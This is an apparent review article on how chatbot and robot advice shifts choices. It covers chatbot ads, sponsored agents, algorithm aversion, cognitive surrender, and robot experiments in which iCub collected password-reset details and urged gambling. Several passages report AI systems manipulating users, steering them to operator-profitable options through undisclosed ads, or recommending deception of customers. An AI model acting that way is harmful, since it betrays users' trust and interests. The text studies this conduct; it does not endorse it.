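# How Hints and Advice from Robots and AI Systems Shift People Toward Self-Serving Choices

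## What counts as a hint, as following it and as a self-serving choice

Researchers study how advice from a robot, chatbot or other program changes people's choices. "Self-serving" can describe two outcomes of this advice. In some studies, the advice tempts people to enrich themselves at someone else's expense, for example by lying for money. In others, it enriches whoever runs the machine at the expense of the person who asked.

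On 6 November 2026 Amazon began letting a small group of invited US customers shop by text message. They write to a contact called "Alexa Shopping", an AI assistant that searches for products, compares them and can complete the purchase (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*). Someone who texts that she is out of dog food gets a few suggestions back. A text message has room for only a few products, so those few get nearly all the attention, and Amazon has not said whether ads will appear in the conversations. If she buys the first brand on the list, the purchase alone doesn't show whether she would have bought it anyway or, if the message changed her choice, who benefited.

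The same questions arise in banking and investing, where more money is at stake. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI to find investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Bank of America reports that its assistant Erica had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, although Erica picks from prewritten responses rather than composing text as ChatGPT does.

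### Hints, advice, persuasion and instructions

A hint is partial information or a suggestion that points toward an option and leaves the choice to the person. *Navigating the Landscape of Hint Generation Research* (Jangra, Mozafari and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition from research on tutoring, in which a hint leaves out the answer but makes the learner more likely to reach it than they would be without the hint. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which city houses the headquarters of the International Monetary Fund, and the hint is that the city lies on the Potomac River, which leaves the learner to work out that it is Washington.

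Hints about choices differ from a tutor's hints, which are meant to lead the learner to the right answer. In a shop or a bank, there may be no single right answer, and whoever gives the hint may care a lot which option the customer picks. Games can include hints of this kind too. For example, researchers had a robot give them in a treasure hunt.

If a bank's chatbot tells a customer choosing between two funds, Blue and Green, only that Blue has the lower yearly fee, it is giving a hint, the weakest form of advice. The customer has to work out what the fee implies and then choose. Advice in the full sense recommends an option, with or without reasons, as in "I'd go with Blue". The customer then doesn't have to draw the conclusion herself, only accept or reject it. With an instruction, such as "select Blue to continue", she can only comply or refuse.

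"Persuasion" describes what a message is for, so it has no place on this scale, and even a hint can persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. It separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the person can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot conversations, keeps "persuasion" for open advocacy that the recipient can judge on its merits, and contrasts it with a stated wish to help that hides an aim to upsell. The wider meaning is more useful for reading experiments, since an experiment can show that choices changed without showing how.

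Steering means moving a person's choice toward an option that the advisor or its operator picked in advance. The operator is the company or person who deploys an AI advisor and can instruct it. Steering can do the user good. If the bank has told its chatbot to promote Blue, the chatbot steers the customer whether Blue is the better fund or the worse one. (Akbulut and colleagues use "steering" in another sense, for the way they prompted the model.)

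All of this assumes that the person still decides. Greubel and colleagues distinguish advice-only systems, which leave the customer to choose and act, from robo-advisors, which turn a customer's details into a portfolio and may also do the trading. Alexa for Shopping can either advise or act for the customer. A customer who picks from three suggestions has taken advice. If she lets the assistant fill the cart and pay, she has delegated the choice, and a hint can no longer influence her decision because she isn't making one.

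### Whose interest the choice serves

A user-serving choice benefits the user at the expense of someone else. An advisor-serving choice benefits the advisor or its operator at the expense of the user. Advice that leads to an advisor-serving choice usually comes from a conflict of interest, in which the advisor or its operator gains if the user picks an option that is not best for the user.

The two definitions leave out a lot of advice, as the table below shows. It sorts advice by who gains and who loses if the user follows it. Most of the examples are invented.

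| User | Advisor or operator | Third parties do fine | Third parties lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gains | A shop's chatbot suggests the dog food the customer needs at a fair price, and the shop makes a sale. | Sales-coaching software recommends misleading customers. The salesperson earns more and the software firm keeps a happy client. |
| Gains | Loses | A bank's chatbot recommends the low-fee fund, and the bank forgoes a commission. | A shop's chatbot explains how to return worn clothes as new. The shop refunds the money and the next buyer gets worn clothes. |
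| Loses | Gains | A bank's chatbot recommends the high-fee fund, and the bank collects the fees. | A shop's chatbot talks a customer into an overpriced, very loud leaf blower. The shop profits and the neighbours put up with the noise. |
| Loses | Loses | A shop's chatbot recommends a part that does not fit. The customer wastes a week and the shop pays for the return. | A shop's chatbot wrongly calls a charger safe. It sets fire to two flats, the customer's and a neighbour's, and the shop pays damages. |

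Misleading customers and returning worn clothes are user-serving choices. Buying the high-fee fund or the leaf blower is advisor-serving. Buying the dog food benefits both the customer and the shop, but it is neither kind of choice because it leaves nobody worse off. The badly fitting part and the charger are just examples of bad advice.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) describes software that analyses recorded sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more. Leib and colleagues warn that, without supervision, such software may detect that deceiving customers is profitable and recommend it. The standard remedies for conflicts of interest don't help here, because the user and the advisor already have the same interests. Aligning their pay would change nothing, and disclosing who profits from the advice would do little to deter a salesperson who profits too.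 The customer has a reason to object but never sees the advice. Leib and colleagues built a version of this into their die-rolling task, in which people can lie about a private roll for more pay. Some of the people who wrote advice stood to earn exactly what their reader earned, so a lie paid both of them at the experimenters' expense. Following such advice is still a user-serving choice, because someone other than the user bears the loss.

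To call a choice advisor-serving, a researcher has to know that it was bad for the user. This is hard to establish, because a customer who takes the riskier of two funds may simply like risk. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by offering two funds that track the same index and differ only in their fees. For any given investment, the fund with lower fees pays out more however the index moves. The fund with higher fees is a dominated option, meaning one that leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative whatever happens.

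Shopping seldom allows such a clean test. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had participants pick an e-book using a chatbot or a search page, with a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue designated "sponsored". If a reader picks a sponsored novel, the chatbot may well have steered her, but nobody can say that she would have enjoyed a different novel more. An experiment like this measures steering, but measuring the harm as well requires a choice like the one between the two funds.

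### Agreeing with advice and being moved by it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people consult a chatbot that recommends Blue, and 80 of them choose Blue. Of 100 similar people who never saw the chatbot, 70 choose Blue, so the advice raised the share by 10 percentage points. Of the 100 who consulted the chatbot, 70 would have chosen Blue anyway, and the advice changed the choice of a third of the 30 who would otherwise have chosen Green.

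Ranking two advisors by the share of people who follow their advice can even put the less influential one first. Suppose another chatbot recommends Green, and only 50 people out of 100 choose it. Since 30 would have chosen Green without the advice, this chatbot shifted the share by 20 points, twice as much as the chatbot whose recommendation 80 people chose.

Even these are net figures. A rise of 10 points could mean that 10 in every 100 people switched to Blue, or that 14 switched to Blue while 4 found the recommendation pushy and went to Green. Comparing two groups cannot show which happened.

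The 70 in the example comes from a no-advice control, a group that makes the same decision without advice. The comparison is valid only if people are randomly assigned to get advice or not. People who seek out a chatbot may be less sure of themselves or more interested in investing, so the groups could have chosen differently even without a chatbot. Random assignment evens out such differences, except for those due to chance, which shrink as the groups grow. The base rate can be high in practice too. In the fund experiment, about 64% of the unadvised investors picked the better fund, so nearly two thirds of people would appear to follow a chatbot that recommended it, even if the chatbot had no influence.

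It also matters whether choices have real consequences. Leib and colleagues point out that earlier work on AI advice in ethical matters mostly asked people what they would prefer in hypothetical scenarios. People lose nothing by saying they would ignore a chatbot's suggestion to lie. In the fund experiment, the investors' earnings depended on the fund they chose, and readers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues could actually receive their book. But participants in the fund experiment earned only £4.46 on average, including a fixed fee of £2.50, and people might be harder to sway when their pension is at stake.

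Some experiments lack a no-advice control, and the comparisons they use instead measure slightly different things. Salvi and colleagues compare choices with a 20% baseline. Because the sponsored books were drawn at random, they are on average no more appealing than the rest, so people whom nobody influences should choose one about a fifth of the time. Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants, asked people to rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the model. Their control group instead read information cards that were deliberately one-sided. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation shifts beliefs than one-sided cards do, which is probably less than the conversation's effect compared with no information at all.

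In the experiment described in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), 179 people each used one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that worked undisclosed ads into its replies, and one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. Because everyone used a chatbot, the results can show the effect of the ads but not of using a chatbot.

### Disclosing the source and disclosing the interest

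Source disclosure means telling the user that the advice comes from an AI, and interest disclosure means telling the user that someone gains from the recommended choice. An advisor can easily provide one without the other, though people tend to lump both together as "transparency". For example, a contact named "Alexa Shopping" makes it fairly plain that the customer is texting a machine, but not whether anyone paid for a brand of dog food to come first.

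Experiments have tested disclosure of the source and disclosure of the interest separately. Leib and colleagues told some participants that an AI algorithm had generated the advice they were about to read, and told others only that there was a 50% chance of this. This tested only source disclosure, because the study's rules barred advice writers from mentioning that they stood to earn money from their advice, so no reader learned about anyone's interest from it. The fund experiment varied whether investors knew about the interest. In one version, the chatbot introduced itself simply as an AI advisor, and investors did not know that it had been instructed to promote a particular fund. In the other, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice.

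Disclosures of interest also vary in detail. The investors knew that the bank could gain, but not how much or from which fund. In one of their conditions, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of the books and labeled those books "Sponsored". Even if the vaguer notice doesn't protect people, a more precise one might still do so.

Companies have begun to make their own disclosures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business pays for and that users can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that these conversations are labeled and run separately from the one the user started. For ads in general, OpenAI promises that it labels them as sponsored and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Users can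 see whether an ad is labeled, but it is much harder for outsiders to verify that ads do not influence answers because, as Salvi and colleagues note, auditing such a system is difficult without access to its objectives and logs.

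## When people follow advice from a machine and when they refuse it

A chatbot can steer only people who take its advice, and most people take less advice than they should, whoever gives it. The standard experiment asks for a number twice. A participant estimates something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise her own. Her weight on advice is the share of the distance she moves:

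weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 149, she has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 6/20 = 0.30. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. The formula is undefined if her first guess matches the advice. It also can't be used for a choice between two funds, where people either switch or don't.

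If a person's errors and the advisor's are independent and equally large on average, she should move halfway toward the advice. A final estimate that gives the advice weight w has an expected squared error of (1 − w)² + w² times that of a single guess, which is smallest at w = 0.5, where the error halves. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews earlier research in which people typically move only 30–35% of the way. At a weight of 0.3, the squared error is 58% of a single guess's, so people still get most of the benefit of a second opinion.

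Psychologists attribute people's tendency to give advice too little weight to egocentrism and overconfidence. People give advice more weight if they paid for it, if an expert gave it or if several people contributed to it. Leib and colleagues note that people are especially reluctant to take advice they didn't ask for. This reluctance may give them some protection when a shop's chatbot recommends a product unprompted.

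Someone who rejects a computer's advice may have nothing against computers. To find out whether the machine is the reason, researchers need to compare it with a human advisor.

### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's reluctance to use algorithms and identified one cause. In the first of its five studies, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They used details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to predict how successful real past students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the students' success from the same data.

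The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results. A second made its own forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then had to bet on either the model or themselves for ten more forecasts, earning a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth.

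The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so betting on the model would have earned participants more ($1.78 instead of $1.38). Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

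The pattern held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It also held in an online study of 1,036 people who predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, although people's errors in that study were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even those people bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

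Inflated expectations may explain part of this. In the airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two, so disappointment alone can't explain why only the model lost support. Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. They may have assumed that a person would correct an error but the model would keep making it.

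*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up paper by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A hint leaves the whole decision to the user, so people should resist it less than a forecast they can only accept or reject.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave people identical advice and varied only the label. In the photograph task, everyone read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds would, on average, revise that guess to 149 with the human label and 152 with the algorithm label.

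The table gives the average weight on advice in four of the experiments by Logg and colleagues.

| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a stranger's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Make a visual estimate, with advice from one person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

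Logg and colleagues described the dating task to 119 academic researchers and offered them a bonus for accurately predicting the results. They reached many of the researchers through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

The algorithm's figure was an average of 314 people's estimates, which is much more accurate than one person's estimate. Participants should therefore have moved almost all the way toward the algorithm's figure and about halfway toward the single person's. As the last row of the table shows, they fell short by 0.66 with the algorithm and by 0.26 with the person. They relied on the algorithm more than on a person, which is algorithm appreciation, but still far less than its accuracy warranted, which is algorithm aversion.

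The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Neither did the people in the 2015 studies who skipped the first stage, and Logg and colleagues point out that those people either preferred the model or had no preference. People seem to be fairly willing to rely on a machine at first and to lose confidence in it once they see it make mistakes.

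This matters for steering because people often don't see an advisor's mistakes. The mock admissions officers saw the true result after each forecast, but an investor who buys the high-fee fund on a chatbot's advice sees only her own balance, not the larger one the other fund would have given her.

### The task, the rival and the gap between opinion and behaviour

Some apparent aversion to machines is attachment to one's own opinion. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people and no feedback. Participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% chose the algorithm's when the alternative was another participant's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

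Professionals can be even less willing to take advice. In another of the experiments, 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public forecast events such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice of either kind. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because the public gave the advice more weight.

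Whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on the task. Leib and colleagues, drawing on work by Castelo and colleagues (2019) among others, write that people readily rely on AI for objective and technical matters such as numerical estimates, data analysis and directions, but are more reluctant to use it for subjective decisions. Participants in the dating experiment were predicting a stranger's taste rather than consulting their own, so the experiment is not a clear counterexample, even though attraction is highly subjective. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays a similar suggestion, that Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, while other research on aversion to algorithms studied decisions people make for themselves.

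Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues tried to fit the conflicting results into one framework in *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only if they believe that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for attention to their individual circumstances. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to prefer AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

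The preference for AI was also stronger when the AI was a physical robot than when it was software. The studies being compared differ in many other ways, so the robot's body may not be the reason.

One would expect people to resist machine advice most when the decision is a moral one. Leib and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), among others, as evidence that people are reluctant to use AI for decisions such as parole or whether to sacrifice one person to save several. But much of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, and a person who would never let a machine decide a prisoner's parole might still follow its suggestion about her own expenses claim.

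People favour machine advice more in their opinions than in their decisions. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when simply asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and that many shift toward the algorithm after learning something about it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a second meta-analysis, which separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference, while those who had to decide preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. Lu and his colleagues also found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

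### What people do with current chatbots

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with ChatGPT-5.5. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, and the researchers promised to carry out the split for anyone who won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice in a live text chat with the chatbot, some chatted with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

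People rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisors, both for trustworthiness and for how convincing its advice was. But there was no statistically significant difference in the average donation, which was £25.80 after a chat with the chatbot, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice.

The chatbot may still have had an effect. Based on a rough calculation from the published statistics, the true difference in donations between the chatbot group and the no-advice control could be anywhere from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A drop of £10 would be a third of the average donation.

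Any effect was small, perhaps because the model adapted to what users already wanted and so gave them little to follow or refuse. In the chat logs, it affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors, and never challenged a user outright. When the researchers simply asked the model how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested a donation in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36.

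People behave differently when a chatbot gives them the answer to a problem. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants consult an AI while working on reasoning problems. Some came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

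Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports on an experiment with 359 people in which those who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The gap would be much wider if users had been checking the answers. Across all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning.

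This is overreliance, which means following advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence is better. It doesn't show algorithm appreciation, which would require a comparison with a human advisor who gave the same answers. The percentages also include people who would have chosen the wrong answer without advice, so they measure how often people agreed with the advice rather than how much it influenced them.

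Even so, following wrong advice four times out of five is hard to reconcile with decades of research in which people moved a third of the way toward the advice. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the classic experiments had to write down their own estimate before they saw the advice. Someone who goes straight to a chatbot can skip that step, and then she has no opinion of her own to be overconfident about.

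Shaw and Nave also tested a way to reduce the problem in an experiment with 450 people. Half received 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the money and the feedback came together, we can't tell which caused the increase. The feedback may have helped by letting people catch the chatbot's mistakes, which would fit the results on algorithm aversion, but shoppers and investors rarely get feedback that fast.

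### Obeying a costly rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would obey a machine when doing so cost them money. Each of 977 US participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents apiece. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest, so pressing it immediately earned $2.

The instructions also included a rule to press the button only after a sign on the screen changed from minus to plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds. By then 12 coins were gone, so obeying the rule cost participants at least $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before starting.

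About half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. The others read that a fellow user of Prolific, the site where the researchers recruited them, had chosen it. Both statements had some basis, because in a pilot, 28% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule, and ChatGPT chose it in 45 of 100 separate chats.

Suri and colleagues predicted that more people would obey the human, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the person's. Researchers can miss a real difference if their study is too small, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, and the whole confidence interval fell within it. "No difference" is therefore a much firmer conclusion in this study than in the donation experiment, which had no such test.

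Of the two rule-setters, participants felt closer to other Prolific users (5.7 on an 11-point scale) than to ChatGPT (3.9). People who felt closer to the source of their rule were more willing to commit to following it at given levels of support from others, but closeness did not significantly predict what they did in the coins task.

Expectations about other people mattered more. Suri and colleagues asked participants whether they would obey the rule if various shares of the others disapproved of breaking it, and some participants' bonuses depended on their answers. With ChatGPT's rule, 44% said they would obey if at most a fifth of the others disapproved, and 74% if more than four fifths did. With the human's rule, the figures were 44% and 80%, and the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant at any level of disapproval.

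The experiment does not establish that ChatGPT has authority of its own. Every participant read the rule in a researcher's instructions, and compliance was about as high in earlier studies where the experimenter set the rule. People may have been obeying the researchers, or following the rule simply because it was a rule. The experiment also had no group without a rule, so it does not show how much either source changed people's behavior.

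The rule was also an instruction, and it had no moral content. Suri and colleagues suggest that the source of a rule could matter more when the rule concerns fairness or safety and people start to ask who is responsible.

### Predictions for morally charged choices

Advice about whether to lie for money differs from advice about a stranger's weight because the person usually already knows the facts. Someone who has rolled a two knows it was a two. She can't use advice to make her report more accurate, but she can learn from it what other people find acceptable, or use it as an excuse.

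Algorithm aversion would lead people to follow a person's advice more than a machine's. Leib and colleagues add a reason specific to moral choices: social norms come from human behaviour, so a human's advice is better evidence of the norm. The framework of Lu and colleagues implies the same, as long as people doubt that a machine is the better judge of right and wrong or feel that the decision depends on their own circumstances.

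Algorithm appreciation predicts the reverse. People who know that a language model learned from a huge amount of human writing may treat its advice as a summary of what most people think, and so give it more weight than one stranger's view. The participants who preferred an average of 314 guesses to a single guess made a similar judgement.

If people mainly want an excuse, it should hardly matter whether the advice comes from a machine or a person, provided that they can share the blame as easily with either. The coins experiment is at least compatible with this. The excuse theory also implies that advice to take the money influences people more than advice to leave it, because nobody needs an excuse for being honest. If the cause is instead overreliance, users who have stopped thinking for themselves should follow a chatbot's advice to be honest as readily as its advice to commit fraud.

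Results so far are mixed on whether AI advice influences people as much as human advice does. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice to lie had the same effect whether it came from an AI or a human. But Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study of economic games by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice made people more generous than AI advice did.

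## Experiments with robots that give hints

A robot can do things that a chatbot in a text window can't, such as pointing at a chair or asking someone to stand closer. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018), a robot used these abilities in something like a con. It gave people correct hints in a treasure hunt and then suggested that they gamble their winnings.

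"Social engineering" is the security industry's term for manipulating people into revealing information or acting against their own interests. Kevin Mitnick, a former hacker, described a sequence in which the attacker researches the target, builds trust, exploits that trust to make the target act, and then uses the result. The treasure hunt follows the first three steps.

### The iCub treasure hunt

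Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes the game in detail. The 61 participants, all Italian, played one at a time in a room full of toys, plants and boxes. Each would win €7.50 for finding five hidden eggs within 20 minutes. iCub, a humanoid robot with big eyes and a soft face, was also in the room. On average, participants judged it to be 11 or 12 years old. The experimenter said nothing about the robot's role in the game and left.

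iCub began with a few minutes of small talk. It asked for the person's full name, birth date, boss's name, pet's name and so on, and most of the questions resembled those that banks and websites use to reset passwords. 92% of participants answered all of them. They also moved from about 1.5 metres away to less than 60 centimetres when iCub asked them to come closer. An experimenter timed iCub's lines during this chat because the speech recognition wasn't good enough, but the robot ran the rest of the game by itself.

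Thirty seconds into the hunt, iCub gave a first hint and explained that people could get more by touching its chest. It had four hints for each egg, all of them correct. It first pointed to the place, then gave three verbal clues, each plainer than the last. For an egg under a green chair, the clues were "green with green", "you use it when you are tired" and "under the chair".

For each egg, between 93% and 100% of people searched where iCub pointed. They asked for about 17 hints each, and they relied on the robot more as the game went on. When people failed to find the first egg where iCub had pointed, many searched elsewhere on their own instead of asking for another hint. When this happened with the fifth egg, everyone asked the robot for another hint.

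This may be a sign of growing trust, as Aroyo believes, but the eggs also got harder to find and time was running out, so a hint was more useful near the end. Only 38 people got as far as looking for the fifth egg, and they may have been keener on hints from the start. Following a pointing robot also takes little trust, since a player can look under the chair and see within seconds if the robot was right.

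The 37 people who found all five eggs then learned there was a sixth. They could keep their €7.50 or stake it on finding this egg, winning €15 if they succeeded and nothing if they failed. If they played on, they got three minutes added to their remaining time. iCub ended with "I think you should give it a try!" All 37 gambled, and 16 found the egg.

At that success rate, the gamble was worth an average of 16/37 × €15, or about €6.49, compared with a certain €7.50. A player needed a 50% chance of finding the egg to break even. With only 37 players, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 59%, so the gamble may not have been a bad one. Players who finished early had more time left, so it may also have been good for some players and bad for others. The players couldn't have known the odds, and they had just found five eggs out of five.

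The researchers paid everyone €15, whether they won, lost or never finished. The players didn't know this when they chose, so the choice was real to them. But it is an imperfect model of a choice that serves the advisor, because nobody behind the robot profited from it and it isn't clear that accepting left the players worse off.

### Whether people would have gambled anyway

All 37 players got both the offer and the encouragement from iCub. The study had no control group that got the offer without the encouragement, for instance as a neutral message on the television screen in the room, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't show how much the robot contributed. If 95% of players would have gambled anyway, iCub changed about two people's minds, but if only half would have, it changed 18 or 19.

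There are reasons to think that the base rate was high. Aroyo acknowledges that €7.50 may have been too little for people to feel they were risking much, and that some players were simply excited to go on with the game. On average, players accepted 1.16 seconds before iCub had finished speaking, and the encouragement was the last thing it said. (The words also appeared on the screen, so a fast reader could have seen them in time.)

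When participants were asked afterwards whether iCub had influenced their decision, 62% said yes and 24% said no. But people are often wrong about why they did something, and the question was leading. Better evidence is that 16 of the 37 gamblers had scored above 90% on a risk-aversion questionnaire. One would expect a few of them to keep the money. Something overcame their caution, but it could have been the fun of the game rather than iCub.

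Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, ran a controlled experiment on risk-taking. They had 180 psychology students, most of them women, inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump added a penny to the student's winnings for that balloon. Students could collect the money at any point, but they got nothing for a balloon that burst first. One group played alone, and another played next to Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper also encouraged them to keep pumping. If a student stopped before 50 pumps, or if a balloon burst, the robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

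The median student in the encouraged group pumped 1.23 times as often as the median student who played alone. The silent robot made almost no difference, so the effect came from what Pepper said rather than from its presence. The paper's statistical test for pumps probably overstates how certain this effect is, because it doesn't account enough for differences between people.

Pepper's advice was good, however. The chance of a burst was 1 in 128 on the first pump, 1 in 127 on the second and so on, which makes every bursting point from 1 to 128 equally likely. Someone who plans to stop after k pumps therefore succeeds with probability (128 − k)/128, and her expected winnings in pence are

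k × (128 − k)/128

Expected earnings per balloon are about 23p for 30 pumps and 30p for 50, peaking at 32p for 64. Encouraging people who stopped before 50 pumps therefore moved them closer to the best strategy. They burst more balloons than people who played alone but earned about 1.2 times as much. A robot that encourages risk doesn't necessarily lead people to a worse outcome, and the same could be true of iCub.

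The students who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, but those Pepper encouraged did not. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the encouragement overrode what people learned from experience. But the students with the silent robot didn't reliably pump less after a burst either, so encouragement can't be the whole explanation.

The treasure hunt was based on the idea that a robot earns trust by giving correct hints and can then use that trust when it makes a request. In this experiment, Pepper had read out some instructions but had not earned trust through hints, and people still took more risks when it told them to. A record of good advice is therefore not necessary for this sort of influence, though it might increase it. Neither experiment tested whether it does. That would require giving some players correct hints and others useless ones, and encouraging only half of each group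 to gamble.

Touch may also affect people's choices. Players had to touch iCub's chest to get hints and again to accept the gamble. *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (2022) used the same balloon task with a small humanoid robot that encouraged risk, and people took more risks when they had physical contact with it.

### A robot that breaks down

In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, so a faulty robot should have less influence. In *Expectations Vs. Reality* (2021), Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues repeated the treasure hunt with an iCub robot that kept malfunctioning. Its voice was distorted when it wished players good luck, it twice stopped pointing halfway through the movement, and one of its spoken clues was replaced by noise. Late in the game it slumped over with a loud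 electrical sound and appeared to restart. For about half the players, iCub explained each fault afterwards, for example saying "I have some trouble moving".

Of the 63 players in the analysis, only 15 found all five eggs. All 15 gambled, and seven won. Across both studies, players accepted all 52 offers to gamble and won 23 times, which would put the value of the gamble at €6.63. Like the first study, the follow-up had no group without encouragement.

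The faults did not clearly reduce people's trust in iCub. One reason is that only 22 of the 63 players noticed all four, even though people in an online test had judged the faults severe. Some players said that robots break down and that the faults hadn't mattered because iCub kept working.

Players found fewer eggs and asked for fewer hints than in the first study, but the robot's faults probably weren't the main cause. The difference was there from the beginning, when iCub's only fault had been garbling "good luck". The new players were also seven years older on average, and several said the prize was much less than their hourly pay. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the faulty or the working robot, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the faults from these differences between the players.

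The researchers randomly assigned people to hear explanations of the fault or not. Some players took the explanations well, and one replied, "Should I call an ambulance?!" But those who heard them didn't trust iCub more than the others did. They asked for about 10 hints each, compared with 12 in the other group, and found iCub less lifelike after the game than before it. They also tended to rate its information as worse, although the hints were identical. Telling people about a fault may mainly draw their attention to it.

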